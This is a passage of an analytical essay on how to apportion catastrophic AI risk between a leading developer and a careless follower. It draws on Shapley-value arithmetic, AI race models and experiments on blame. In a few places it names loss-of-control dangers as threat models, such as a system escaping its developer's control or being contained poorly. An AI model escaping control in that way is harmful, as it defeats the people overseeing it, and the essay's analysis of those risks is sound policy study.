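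If B is as careful as A, its system adds 1 point a year. B then adds 2.5 points when both companies build and would have added 1.5 without A, so the but-for contributions are 4 points for A and 2.5 for B. A has the larger share under every rule, even without acceleration, because its system has existed for six months longer. The case for putting more of the risk on B therefore depends heavily on B's carelessness.

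B's carelessness can also be measured directly. If B had matched A's safeguards, it would have cut the total from 10.5 points to 5.5 without giving up its product. Mu and Najib's calculation similarly compares what each car did with what it could have done, rather than with a world without that car. *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) likewise measures each action's risk against a baseline in which experts have replaced every action with a safe one.

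The choice of period can matter as much as anything the companies do. Over one year, an equal split gives A 70% of the risk, because B would not have finished by the end of the year without A. Over six years, A's share falls to 33%, because A still sped B up by only one year, while B's system has been adding 3 points a year for much longer. This gives critics of A a reason to choose a short period and critics of B a reason to choose a long one. It is a question of fact how long the systems would keep adding risk before better defences or newer systems replaced them.

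The original calculation also assumes that nobody would have taken A's place. Suppose an equally careful company would have reached the same point three months after A, with B six months behind that company. Without A, the replacement's system would add 2.75 points and B's would add 6.75, for a total of 9.5. A's but-for contribution falls from 6 points to 1, which is the combined effect of bringing both systems forward by three months.

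More followers increase A's points but can reduce its percentage. If A alone accelerates three companies identical to B, an equal split gives A 7.5 points and each follower 6. A then bears more responsibility than any single follower, but its share of the total falls from 43% to 29%.

The result also depends on who counts as a party. Suppose B needed an investor, who could have refused. The Shapley value then divides the acceleration effect among three parties, so A gets 1 point of it instead of 1.5. A's total falls to 4 points, but A becomes the largest single contributor because B and its investor have 3.25 each. Sempere gives a similar example in which a charity's reminders lead 500,000 more people to get vaccinated. The charity gets credit for 250,000 of them if the government counts as one party, but only about 45,000 if it counts as ten necessary agencies.

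### Risks too large to add

The yearly figures in the example are hazard rates, meaning the chance of catastrophe per unit of time given that none has happened yet. Adding them slightly overstates the total risk, because the third year's risk counts only if no catastrophe happened in the first two. The exact chance of a catastrophe over the three years is 1 − e^(−0.105), or 9.97% instead of 10.5%. A's share under an equal split is still 43% when calculated with exact figures.

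The approximation fails when the risks are large. If both hazard rates were twenty times as high, adding them would give a meaningless 210%, while the true chance of catastrophe would be 88%. The but-for contributions would be about 28 points for A and 43 for B. Their sum, 71, is now less than the total because in many cases either company alone would have caused a catastrophe, so removing one would not have prevented it.

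In an extreme case, the but-for contributions can all be zero. Sempere imagines ten people who each copy and publish GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, where the first copy published does all the damage. No one's copy makes a difference given the other nine, but the Shapley value assigns each person a tenth of the harm. Ferey and Dehez apply the rule to legal cases of this kind in *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value*.

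This affects how far marginal risk can excuse a follower. The online post *marginal risk is bs* calls the idea an excuse to keep building dangerous AI systems, and gives the example of a laboratory whose poor security creates a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. If a second laboratory independently ran the same risk, the monthly total would be 1.99%, so each would still add 0.99 percentage points. A rival greatly reduces a company's marginal risk only if the rival would probably have caused the same harm anyway, or if, as some models of AI races assume, risk depends only on the most advanced system. In the second case, B would add nothing while it was behind A.

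### What the arithmetic leaves open

All three ways of assigning the acceleration effect use the same four totals, so the totals can't show which is right. Shapley's paper assumes that such totals adequately describe the situation, but here they leave out what B's managers knew, whether A tried to provoke a race and how easily either company could have stopped. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) warns that under the Shapley value, people who contribute more to a joint task may get more of the blame, which may not match ordinary ideas of responsibility.

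The Shapley value splits the acceleration effect equally because neither company could have produced it alone. This assumes that going first makes no moral difference. Sempere sees ignoring the order as an advantage, because donors then can't claim more credit by waiting for others to commit. But people who compare A with B disagree partly about whether going first matters morally. Critics who stress B's free choice have a reason to hold B responsible for the whole effect, and those who stress what A could foresee have a reason to hold A responsible for at least some of it.

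Unequal splits are possible too. Dehez notes that Shapley himself considered giving otherwise identical parties different weights, set outside the calculation. In law, the weights can reflect how negligent each person was. Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value*, argue that this approach matches an influential American restatement of the law, which divides damages first by causation and then by responsibility. If a court first judged B to be twice as much at fault as A, B would bear 2 of the 3 points and A's share of the total would be 38%.

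The best rule may also depend on the behaviour it is meant to encourage. *Efficient liability assignment under shock propagation* (Gudmundsson, Hougaard and colleagues, 2026) studies supply chains in which one cancelled delivery forces another. If each firm pays only for the loss it causes directly, the first firm may cancel a cheap contract that sets off a long chain of losses, when cancelling a slightly more expensive one would have caused no further losses. The paper proposes charging each firm a fixed percentage of the total loss, and one version of the rule assigns the largest percentage to the firm where the chain starts.

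If A had to pay only for its own 3 points, it would have no financial reason to limit how much it accelerated B. If A were charged for the whole acceleration effect instead, B would have no financial reason to wait, because it would pay for 4.5 points whether it finished after six months or the full 18. If each company paid for its entire but-for contribution, both would have a reason to hold back, but together they would pay for 13.5 points of risk when the total was only 10.5.

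## What models of AI races say about leaders and followers

The calculations for A and B treated each company's speed and care as fixed. Real companies choose both, partly in response to their rivals. Economists and political scientists study these choices with race models, in which each developer does whatever serves it best given what the others do. They look for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no developer could do better by changing only its own.

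Anyone who builds such a model has to assume whose actions create the danger, and that assumption largely determines which company the risk is attributed to. Suppose A is ahead and the yearly risks are the same as before, 1 percentage point from A's system and 3 from B's. If only the winner of the race can cause a catastrophe, and A has won, the risk is 1 point a year and B adds nothing to it directly. The same is true if only the most advanced system can cause one. If either system can, the risk is 4 points a year and three quarters of it comes from B's system, even though the companies behave the same way in all three cases.

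A follower can also raise the risk indirectly by making the leader hurry. Race models are most useful for studying this pressure, which the earlier arithmetic left out.

### Only the winner's care matters

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, describe several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. The race works like this:

1. Chance gives each team a capability c, between 0 and a maximum μ.
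2. Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s. The team with the highest score wins by building its AI first.
4. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The other teams' precautions make no difference.
5. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. The number e is the enmity between the teams. At 0 they don't mind who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

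When all teams know each other's capabilities, the most capable team always wins, but its safety level depends on its lead over the second most capable team. Suppose A's capability is 0.2 higher than B's and the enmity is 0.5. If A chooses safety level s, B can overtake it only by choosing a level below s − 0.2. Winning that way is worth almost s − 0.2 to B, while letting A win is worth 0.5 × s. B has no reason to overtake if s is at most 0.4, so A sets s at 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%.

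In general, the leader's safety is the gap divided by the enmity, capped at 1. If the gap in the example shrinks to 0.1, A's safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. If the gap is 0.5 or more, A can win while taking every precaution.

Only A's system could cause the disaster in this race, but the whole 60% risk depends on both companies being present. A gives up safety only because B is competing with it, and if A were absent, B would win and could take full care. Each company's but-for contribution is therefore 60 points, and the Shapley value assigns 30 points to each.

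If A could commit to complete safety before B chose its own safety level, B would win with a level just under 0.8, and the chance of disaster would be about 20% instead of 60%. If B had time to respond this way, A could not justify its haste by arguing that a more careless company would otherwise win.

Armstrong and colleagues also find that the race is safest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. With two teams, a maximum capability of 1 and an enmity of 1, their formulas give a 50% chance of disaster when no team knows any capability and 67% when every team knows them all. With five teams, the figures are 80% and 83%. On these assumptions, a follower that reveals how close it is to the leader makes the leader more reckless.

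That conclusion depends on the highest score always winning. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) allows for luck in a similar race between two states developing a military technology. If the states' scores are k₁ and k₂, the first state wins with probability e^(mk₁) ÷ (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂)), where e is now the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and m measures how decisive a lead is. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning when m is 1 and 98% when m is 20.

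When states can see each other's capabilities, those that are far apart compete less, while those that are close cut their precautions sharply. Compared with a race in which each state knows only its own capability, the second effect outweighs the first only when small leads are highly decisive. A close follower is therefore most dangerous when the leader expects to lose everything from even a narrow defeat.

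### Only the most advanced system matters

Armstrong and colleagues model a race with a single finish line. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) instead study how far two companies will push a technology that may become more dangerous as it advances. Both companies advance at the same steady speed, and each can stop but cannot restart.

The hazard rate of a catastrophe is λ(T), where T is the higher of the two companies' technology levels, so a second company just behind the leader adds nothing to it. The danger comes from developing the technology, not from using it, so the risk ends once both companies stop developing it. A catastrophe permanently ends both companies' profits.

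A company that continues developing AI can earn more, but it might lose everything. If another month of work would raise all its future profits by 3% and carry a 2% chance of catastrophe, continuing is worthwhile. It stops being worthwhile once the monthly chance of catastrophe reaches 3%. Fudenberg and Koh's stopping threshold is the level at which these two rates are equal for a company that is tied with its rival and assumes the rival will go no further.

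If each company immediately sees when the other stops, the frontier never passes this threshold. A company that stops there knows its rival will notice and want to stop too, because the rival will have nobody left to keep up with.

Competition can still push the threshold much further. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, each company's market share depends on how advanced it is compared with its rival. With their illustrative numbers, the threshold is at a technology level of about 3.5, compared with about 1.0 if the companies split the market equally whatever they built. Competition takes the frontier more than three times as far in this example, even though the follower adds no hazard of its own.

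Delayed news makes stopping harder. A company that stops first loses ground to a rival that keeps going, and is still exposed to the danger the rival creates. If news travels slowly enough, each company's best response to a rival that keeps racing is to keep racing too, so there is an equilibrium in which neither stops and a catastrophe is certain. If news travels fast enough, both companies stop, but each would rather stop second, so they may go somewhat past the threshold.

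Trust also matters. Fudenberg and Koh quote Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who was asked in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to get.

Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each company might be a type that never stops racing, and that its rival can't tell. If trust is low enough, every equilibrium ends in catastrophe, even when both companies are willing to stop. At a middle level of trust, the companies may stop at once or never. At a high level, two willing companies are unlikely to race forever, and doubling the odds that a rival is willing to stop cuts the upper limit on the chance of racing forever to a quarter of its previous value.

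Faster news can even make it harder to coordinate on stopping, because each company loses less by waiting for proof that the other has stopped. In one example, the technology is so dangerous that stopping can be worthwhile even if each company sees only an 8% chance that the other is willing to stop. The companies can coordinate on stopping if news takes less than 0.6 units of time to arrive or more than about 2.3, but not if it takes between 0.6 and 2.3.

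In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh let the companies pause and resume, and let safety improve over time. Their safety threshold is the highest capability that is free of catastrophic risk, given the current state of safety research and institutions. It rises at a fixed speed g, which is slower than the companies' top speed of 1. If D is the distance of the capability frontier above this threshold, the hazard rate is:

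- zero when D is zero or less;
- λ₀ + φ(D) when D is more than zero, where λ₀ is a fixed minimum and φ(D) is a part that can grow with the distance.

Here a pause does not end the danger at once. Systems that are already too advanced stay dangerous until safety catches up with them.

In one equilibrium, both companies race at full speed forever. In another, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, the follower races while the leader advances to a chosen distance above the safety threshold, then pauses until safety or the follower catches up. Once the companies are level with each other and with the threshold, they advance together at speed g and run no risk. The leader's pause resembles burning the lead, or pausing while ahead to work on safety until rivals catch up, except that safety in this model improves at the same rate whatever the leader does. If safety is too far behind when the race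 begins, the leader never pauses.

Whether pacing works depends on the danger and on profits. Suppose a company's profits grow at rate α as its own capability rises and shrink at rate β as its rival's does. If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), the companies cannot keep pacing for ever. If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and unrestrained racing is not. Between these values, both are. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = ½, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. (Where the hazard varies, Fudenberg and Koh use the constant hazard that would make racing equally valuable.)

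Fudenberg and Koh work through a case with those numbers and a hazard of 0.9, in which the leader is slightly ahead and exactly at the safety threshold. If the leader expects the follower to pace after catching up, it slows down. If it expects the follower to keep racing, it races too, because racing would earn it 0.3448 for each unit of its initial profit rate, about 1.5% more than the 0.3396 it would earn by slowing down.

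On these assumptions, a follower that races to catch up is harmless while it is behind. It has a reason to hurry, since the leader is less willing to wait for a slow rival. The danger comes from what the leader expects the follower to do after catching up. A credible promise to pace itself from then on could therefore reduce the risk more than slowing down beforehand.

Secrecy makes such promises harder to believe. If companies see only each other's released systems, one can race unnoticed until its next release. With g = ½ and a delay of a year, it gains a lead worth half a year's work at full speed before its rival can react. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators with access to internal models, such as METR, could shorten the delay. The leader's unreleased models also add to the risk because rivals that suspect it of racing in secret have less reason to hold back.

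### Everyone's conduct matters

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, models rival states that can deploy a technology before learning how to make it safe. When hostility is only moderate, or the state that is behind (the laggard) has little capability, the laggard deploys a risky technology only if it draws level with its rival. If the states are bitter enemies and the laggard is fairly close behind, it cuts corners on safety to gamble for an advantage.

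A calculation with invented numbers shows why both conditions matter. Suppose B will certainly lose if it waits. If it instead deploys a poorly understood system, it has a 50% chance of winning, a 30% chance of causing a disaster and a 20% chance that the system fails harmlessly and B loses. A disaster counts as a loss of 100.

| B's situation | Cost of losing | Expected cost of waiting | Expected cost of gambling |
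|---|---|---|---|
| Bitter enemy, fairly capable | 80 | 80 | 30 + 0.2 × 80 = 46 |
| Mild rival, fairly capable | 20 | 20 | 30 + 0.2 × 20 = 34 |
| Bitter enemy, with only a 5% chance of winning | 80 | 80 | 30 + 0.65 × 80 = 82 |

Only a laggard that is both bitter and fairly capable gambles. If it caught up, it would have a chance of winning without gambling, so the danger to both states would fall. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, a wider gap always allows the leader to be safer. But if the follower can also cause a disaster, a leader that pulls a little further ahead may make its rival desperate enough to gamble.

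Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which both states' precautions affect safety. They find that the race becomes more dangerous as the eventual loser's effect on safety grows relative to the eventual winner's, regardless of how much the states know about each other. They attribute this to a public-good effect. A state that takes precautions lowers its own chance of winning, but everyone benefits from the added safety. The more the outcome also depends on the other state's precautions, the less each state gains from its own.

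This result supports people who worry about followers, though it doesn't depend on followers being worse. The winner takes less care too when it controls only part of the outcome. If B's system puts A's customers and neighbours at risk anyway, A gains less from its own expensive safeguards.

A follower can also learn from the leader's mistakes. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two companies, each with a system that may be unsafe. Each can release its system now, or test it first and decide later. A company that releases first wins a larger share of the market. An early release also reveals whether the system is safe, but if it isn't, the company can withdraw it only after it has done harm. Because companies build AI in similar ways, if one system is unsafe, the other probably is too.

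This gives each company a reason to wait for the other to release first. If the two systems are certain to be alike, B learns everything it needs to know from A's release. If the system turns out to be unsafe, A bears part of the harm and the public bears the rest. B bears none of it and can release a safe system later. When testing is imprecise, both companies may delay release for this reason, even though releasing early would earn them more in total.

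When being first is valuable enough, both companies release too early instead. This is more likely when their systems are similar, because similarity raises the chance that both are safe, and a head start is worth most against a rival that would otherwise compete successfully. In some cases, each company would wait if it expected the other to wait, but rushes because it fears missing out. A leader that releases early can then start a race that neither company wanted.

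Choi and colleagues show that a follower can reduce the danger by waiting, but only if it uses what it learns. B, which sells its system with few checks, does not use what it learns. Choi and colleagues also assume that a company can withdraw an unsafe system in time to prevent further harm. This assumption fits a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice much better than it fits a system that has escaped its developer's control or one whose weights are already online.

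*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) calculates how much risk racing might add. In the model, three equally advanced companies are moving from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses what share of its computing power to devote to making its AI more capable. Any company's AI could cause a catastrophe that destroys all three.

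When the companies race, they spend half their computing power on this research, finish in 18 months and run a 75% risk of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff, the same progress takes 69 months and the risk is 6%. The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the risk from racing is 25% instead, the common rule reduces it to about 4%.

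The model does help explain why companies might race so hard. Gan measures the benefit of delay by how much it reduces the cumulative hazard, which is the hazard rate added up over time. Under the common rule, another month of delay is worthwhile if it lowers this total by at least 0.25 points. A racing company requires a reduction of at least 8.3 points. Impatience accounts for 0.25 points, and another 0.5 comes from each company ignoring the danger it creates for the other two. The remaining 7.5 points come from the contest for commercial leadership.

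That breakdown can mislead because the causes reinforce each other. Removing the contest closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule if it is removed first, but only 39% if it is removed second. Gan therefore also reports the average, 65%, which is the Shapley value applied to two causes instead of two companies. With a 25% risk from racing, the average falls to 44%.

Pressure from one more competitor could raise the risk substantially. In Gan's model, the risk is 53% with two companies and 22 percentage points higher with three. Gan assumes that the danger at any given common speed doesn't depend on the number of companies, so the whole increase comes from the companies racing faster.

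One company's restraint reduces the risk, but by much less than a common rule would. If one of the three slows to the common rule's pace, the others cut their research from 50% to 35% of their computing power, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. That is 27% of the reduction the common rule would bring. But the rivals' response depends on the size of the commercial prize, and with a smaller prize they may respond to slight restraint by speeding up.

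Gan also considers an ideal form of open source, in which every company immediately publishes its findings about capability. The companies then slow to the pace of the common rule, because no company can get ahead and each one's research moves the whole industry forward. So the leader has a reason to hurry only when copying takes time, since the delay leaves it some reward for being first. But the model treats catastrophe as a loss of control, and Gan does not account for the risk that publishing everything could also give attackers the means to misuse AI.

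Better safety methods may not help as much as they seem to, because companies can respond by going faster. In Gan's model, if every company raises the share of its computing power it devotes to safety from 5% to 25%, the risk falls only from 75% to 54%, partly because they also raise their spending on capability research. *Safety Not Guaranteed* includes a stronger version of this effect, in which making a technology safer can increase the overall danger by leading states to deploy it when they would otherwise have held back.

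### Which dangers fit each assumption

Counting only the winner's precautions makes sense if the first system is so powerful that its developer, or the system itself, could prevent anyone else from building another. That assumption does not fit the autumn of 2026, when the lead changed several times within weeks and each company kept releasing systems after losing it. It fits misuse especially badly because attackers can use the second system too.

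Counting only the most advanced system fits the risk that AI becomes uncontrollable at some unknown level of capability. If A's system reaches a given level without harm, B's might be expected to do so too. That expectation is reasonable if the danger depends only on the technology, but much less so if it depends on how carefully each company trains and contains its system, because B's could then escape even though A's did not.

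*Racing to Ruin* assumes that the danger ends when development stops, which fits an accident during training better than a lasting risk from systems already in use. This assumption matters because, if crossing a threshold leaves a permanent risk, Fudenberg and Koh find that raising the danger by the same amount at every level makes companies race for longer. The companies already stand to lose so much that they have less left to protect.

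The assumption that risk depends on every company's conduct fits misuse, theft and any loss of control that could begin at several companies independently. It is the only one of the three assumptions that fits A and B, since B's system is dangerous because of its poor safeguards, not because it is the most advanced. Even models that make this assumption may understate the follower's contribution to the risk. If attackers need only one unguarded system, the least careful company largely determines the risk, but none of the models makes the risk depend on that company alone.

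Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* assumes that followers add little risk of their own in order to study something else, so it isn't evidence for that claim. They suggest that if a second company near the frontier mattered almost as much as the leader, stopping first might backfire. It would make the race less dangerous for the rival, which might then race for longer.

### What the models leave out

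The most important omission from these models is copying. Except in Gan's open-source case, no company builds faster because a rival has shown that something is possible. Armstrong and colleagues assign each team's capability by chance, and Fudenberg and Koh give both companies the same top speed whatever the other has achieved. The models therefore leave out the acceleration effect, which is central to the case against the leader. Including it could make leading look worse, both because it adds risk and because it would shorten the leader's lead.

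The companies in these models also know more than real developers do. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, for example, both companies know how the hazard depends on capability, whereas real developers disagree about this and may not know when they have crossed a dangerous threshold. The developer that most underestimates the danger has the least reason to stop, and it could set the pace for the others whether it starts as the leader or as a follower.

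In Fudenberg and Koh's models and in Gan's, a catastrophe matters to a company only because it ends the company's own profits. Managers who also cared about everyone else would have more reason to slow down, and Fudenberg and Koh note that this would make pacing easier to sustain. But managers would have less reason to slow down if they expected to leave before anything went wrong. Researchers can test some of these assumptions about motives in laboratory races, by observing how people choose when their own caution might let a rival win.

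A company that plays its equilibrium strategy may still be to blame, because an equilibrium shows how a company would pursue its goals, not whether it should have them.

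## Experiments on racing and on blame

In race models, companies work out which choice serves them best and make it. Experiments can test how people actually choose when caution might make them lose a race. They can also show whom onlookers blame when several people contribute to a bad outcome one after another.

### A race for money

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired people online and asked each to run a company in a technological race. The race worked like this:

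1. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a player forward 1 step and Unsafe 1.5 steps.
2. Unsafe also paid 1.4 units of the game's currency more than Safe in that round, whatever the rival did.
3. After each round, the players saw each other's choice, progress, earnings and risk.
4. The race lasted at least five rounds. After the fifth round and every later one, it had a 20% chance of ending.
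5. The player with more steps at the end won 100 units, worth £2. Players who tied got 50 each.
6. A player who won or tied could then suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance of this was a maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe.

The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In the 60% group, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds therefore had a 30% chance of a setback. The table shows what each player could expect to earn from some simple strategies and how often people chose Unsafe from the second round on.

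| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Always Safe against a rival who is always Unsafe | Unsafe choices people made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 units | 61.2 units | 5.4 units | 64% |
| 60% | 59 units | 27.2 units | 5.4 units | 56% |
| 90% | 59 units | 6.8 units | 5.4 units | 56% |

At a maximum risk of 60%, two players who always chose Safe could expect to earn more than twice as much as two who always chose Unsafe. But a player who stayed Safe while the rival did not would lose the race and earn very little.

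Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han publicly registered their main predictions. They expected players to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected players' general attitude to risk, measured by a choice between six gambles, to affect how often players chose Unsafe. The results supported neither prediction.

The researchers added the 10% group later. Its members chose Unsafe somewhat more often, but 67 of the 97 were South African, compared with 24 of the 105 in the 60% group. The difference in Unsafe choices was not statistically significant in regressions that controlled for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

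### Who took the risks

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 players. They had not registered these analyses in advance, so the results are better treated as hypotheses to test than as confirmed findings.

The clearest pattern was that players followed their rival's example. Take a player who had just chosen Safe, was roughly level in the race, and would have had an even chance of choosing Unsafe next. If the rival had just chosen Unsafe, that chance rose to about 65%. The p-value, which is the probability of seeing at least so strong a pattern if there were no real effect, was 0.002 or less. (Researchers usually call a result significant if it is below 0.05.)

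Some of this pattern may come from pairs in which both players were inclined to take risks from the start. In a separate regression that allowed each pair its own baseline, the estimated effect of the rival's choice was less than half as large, with a p-value of 0.057.

The evidence that falling behind makes people take risks is weaker, although the paper's title states it as the main finding. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third in one full version of the analysis (p = 0.048). In another full version, which left out the player's first-round choice, the effect was slightly smaller (p = 0.113). After a player's own Unsafe choice, the estimated effect was reversed, and players who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again.

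Winners also chose Unsafe more often on average than losers. The rules of the game guarantee this, because Unsafe moves a player half a step further than Safe and there is no other way to get ahead. In an eight-round race, for example, one player might choose Unsafe in the first five rounds and Safe in the last three, finishing with 10.5 steps, while the other chooses Safe in the first four and Unsafe in the last four, finishing with 10. The winner made five Unsafe choices and the loser four, but only the loser, who was behind, chose Unsafe in the last three rounds.

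Both sides of the debate about AI companies could cite such a race. People who blame followers could point to the last three rounds, when the leader had become careful and the follower was taking risks to catch up. People who blame the leader could reply that it got ahead by taking risks and that the follower then did the same.

However, the game is a poor model of companies A and B. A took the lead while guarding its system well, but no player in the game can take the lead by being careful. A player who is behind also can't learn from the leader's progress, so the game has no acceleration effect.

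### A private setback and a shared catastrophe

A setback in this game cost the winner money but did not harm the rival or anyone else. This is the most important difference from a real AI race, where a catastrophe caused by B's system would also harm A, A's customers and people who had never used either company's products.

Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback, so a player who was sure to lose could choose Unsafe at no risk and collect the extra 1.4 units each round. Players who were behind may therefore have chosen Unsafe more often because they had less to lose, rather than because they feared falling further behind.

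At a maximum risk of 90%, staying behind could even be the better strategy. Against a rival who always chose Unsafe, a player who began with Safe and then copied the rival's previous choice would finish half a step behind and avoid the setback risk entirely. That player could expect 16.6 units, compared with 6.8 from always choosing Unsafe and tying. Finishing second does not protect a company from a catastrophe in this way.

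Starting Safe and then copying was the only equilibrium at 90% among the four strategies that Fernández Domingos and Han compared. Two players who both used it would never choose Unsafe, yet people in the 90% group chose Unsafe 56% of the time. This is a reason to be cautious about race models that assume equilibrium behaviour, although company managers have more time and far more money at stake than people playing a short online game.

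It is hard to guess how sharing the risk would have changed people's choices. Some might have taken more care because they could hurt others, while some might have taken less because their own caution would no longer protect them from a reckless rival.

### Blaming people who act in turn

Other experiments have asked people to judge contributors who act in sequence. In Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2012), *When contributions make a difference*, 41 people judged teams of three athletes in an invented sport. The athletes performed in turn and could score up to 10 points each, and a team needed 15 points to qualify for the Olympics.

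In some teams, all three athletes had the same low score, but the first two had done so badly that the team could no longer qualify. In these cases, participants gave the third athlete about 2 points less blame than the others on a ten-point scale. If the team could still have qualified when the third athlete began, participants blamed all three about equally.

In a second experiment, with 78 people, the athletes did not know one another's scores. When all three scores were the same, the third athlete no longer got less blame, even if the team had already failed. So participants reduced the blame only when the athlete knew the result was settled. People might likewise not excuse B's managers if they released their system without knowing that thieves had already posted A's weights online.

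Even when the result was known to be settled, participants blamed a third athlete who performed badly more than one who performed well. People might therefore have some sympathy for B if it said that the dangerous capability already existed, but they would probably still blame it for skipping the checks. The comparison is limited because an athlete who stops trying after the team has lost does no further harm, while a second unguarded AI system might.

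Order also matters when no one knows the result in advance. In *Judgments of cause and blame*, Lagnado and Channon (2008) described sequences of events that ended badly and asked people to rate how much each event caused the outcome and how much blame it deserved. Participants rated later events higher overall than earlier ones. They also gave higher ratings to actions that were intentional or whose harm was easy to foresee. If B acts after A and knows more about the danger, both facts would tend to count against it.

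*The good, the bad, and the timely* (Reuter, Kirfel and colleagues, 2014) separated the effect of the order in which people act from the effect of what they do. The researchers recruited 2,022 people online and told them about Alice and Zoe, who work in different rooms of the same company. Nobody knows that if two people are logged in to the central computer at once, it sends an empty email to an address that doesn't exist. In some versions, one woman logged in before the other, and participants tended to name the later one as the cause even though both had done the same thing. This tendency almost disappeared when the earlier woman had broken a rule and the later one had not.

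The two women acted independently, whereas A's progress helped B. Reuter and colleagues describe a closer parallel, a 2007 study by McClure, Hilton and Sutton of events that create an opportunity for later ones. People named the later event as the cause when both events were physical, but named both when both were human actions. That suggests the public might see A as a cause of what B did, even though B chose freely.

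### When one person starts it and another carries it out

The most detailed recent evidence concerns people who work together. *Attribution of Responsibility Between Agents in a Causal Chain* (Cheung, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies in which one person tells another to harm someone. In the first, 90 people read that Adam had given Ben instructions for an attack on Veronica, who died of her injuries. The researchers converted the participants' ratings into shares, which gave Ben 58% of the causal responsibility and 54% of the blame. The gap in blame between the two men was small but statistically clear.

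The second study, with 256 people, sometimes added another event between the attack and the final harm. In one version, Veronica survived with a damaged leg, which later caused her to fall down some stairs and die. When such an event was added, participants saw both men as less of a cause but did not blame them significantly less, and they still judged Ben more harshly than Adam. The fourth study, with 384 people, did not find this drop in causal ratings.

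Intentions mattered more. In the third study, with 136 people, participants judged Adam and Ben about equally if Adam had wanted Veronica dead. If Adam had only wanted Ben to rough her up, 73% of participants gave Ben the maximum blame and 45% gave it to Adam. A leading AI company that does not want anyone to release an unguarded system is more like Adam in the second scenario, and it has a stronger case for less blame than he does because it gave its follower no instructions.

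*If not me, then who?* (Wu and Gerstenberg, 2024) cites a 2020 study by Gantman and colleagues that found the opposite ranking, with people holding the person who made a decision more responsible than the person who carried it out. Either finding could count against B, whose managers both decided to build the system and had it built. But if the public thought A had decided for the whole industry that such systems should exist, the 2020 finding would count against A.

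In their last study, Cheung and colleagues also asked participants how likely the harm would have been without each man. Participants put the chance at 15% without Adam and 23% without Ben, so they thought Adam was more necessary, but they considered Ben more of a cause and more to blame. A calculation showing that the leader had the larger but-for contribution might therefore do little to change whom the public blames.

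Participants thought it quite likely that Adam would have found someone else if Ben had refused. Those who thought this more likely blamed Adam more, but they did not blame Ben significantly less. By contrast, being replaceable reduced people's share of the credit in Wu and Gerstenberg's three experiments, in which villagers with different skills built ships together. The more easily another villager could have done someone's job, the less responsible participants held that person for the finished ship.

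These results may differ because one set of experiments was about praise and the other about blame. People may also accept the replaceability argument more readily when it excuses their own actions. Wu and Gerstenberg describe a 2013 experiment by Falk and Szech in which more people were willing to have a mouse killed for money when they decided through a market trade than when they decided alone. Traders could tell themselves that someone else would make the deal if they refused.

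Blame can also depend on how people's work combines. In three experiments, Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2012), in *Finding fault*, found that people who failed at their part of a group task got more blame if a teammate had succeeded and the task required both of them to succeed. They got less if the teammate's successful work could replace theirs. Safeguards against misuse are more like the first case. Attackers need only one unguarded system, so both companies must guard theirs. If B fails to do so, it wastes much of A's effort, and people may blame B more as a result.

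*Causes, Enablers and the Law* reports that the total blame people assign grows with the number of people involved. The public could therefore blame B more than A and still blame A severely.

### Public blame and deserved blame

These experiments suggest that the public would probably blame B more than A if a catastrophe came through B's unguarded system. Like a financial charge, that expectation would give followers more reason to take care and the leader less reason to limit how much it speeds them up.

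The prediction is uncertain because none of these experiments involved a company copying a rival's technology. Cheung and colleagues' participants judged accomplices, while A and B are competitors. Participants also knew the outcome and who had done what, but after a real catastrophe the public might not know which company first built the dangerous system or how much the other learned from it.

Even an accurate prediction of public blame would not show who deserved it. Reuter and colleagues found that people were more likely to name someone as the cause of an outcome if that person had broken a rule, even when the rule had nothing to do with the outcome. If A had broken an unrelated tax law, some people might hold it more responsible for a catastrophe, although the offence had not made the catastrophe more likely.

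Public opinion can also conflict with the law. Cheung and colleagues' participants blamed the attacker more than the man who sent him, whereas British and American criminal law generally treats someone who hires a killer as at least as culpable as the killer. A larger survey could measure more precisely how many people disagree with the law, but deciding which view is right requires a moral argument.

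## How markets, courts and climate policy treat pioneers and latecomers

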